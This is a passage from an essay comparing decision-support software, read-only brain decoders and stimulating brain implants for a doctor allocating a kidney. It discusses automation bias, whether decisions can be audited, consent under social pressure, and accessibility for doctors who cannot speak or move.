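All three arrangements can influence the doctor. Software can cause automation bias, but a hospital can detect its influence by recording the doctor's provisional choice before showing the advice. A read-write implant may already be influencing the doctor when they make that first choice, so the hospital has no reliably unaffected answer for comparison.

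Inspection matters most after something goes wrong. If a patient's family asks why someone else got the kidney, the hospital can show them what the software recommended and what the doctor wrote. With a decoder, investigators also need to confirm that the recorded answer was the doctor's. With stimulation, they may know exactly when the current flowed but be unable to tell whether the doctor would have chosen differently without it.

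Consent could become more important if implants spread. Renaud cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey that asked US adults about brain chips that help people process information much faster and more accurately. 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, and 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. A doctor who got an implant only to keep up with colleagues would have consented, but under more pressure than a new computer program creates.

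The case for an implant is stronger for a doctor who cannot speak or move and finds eye tracking or a switch too slow or tiring. A read-only BCI could give the doctor access to the same software everyone else uses, and the software would not need to read their moral reactions.
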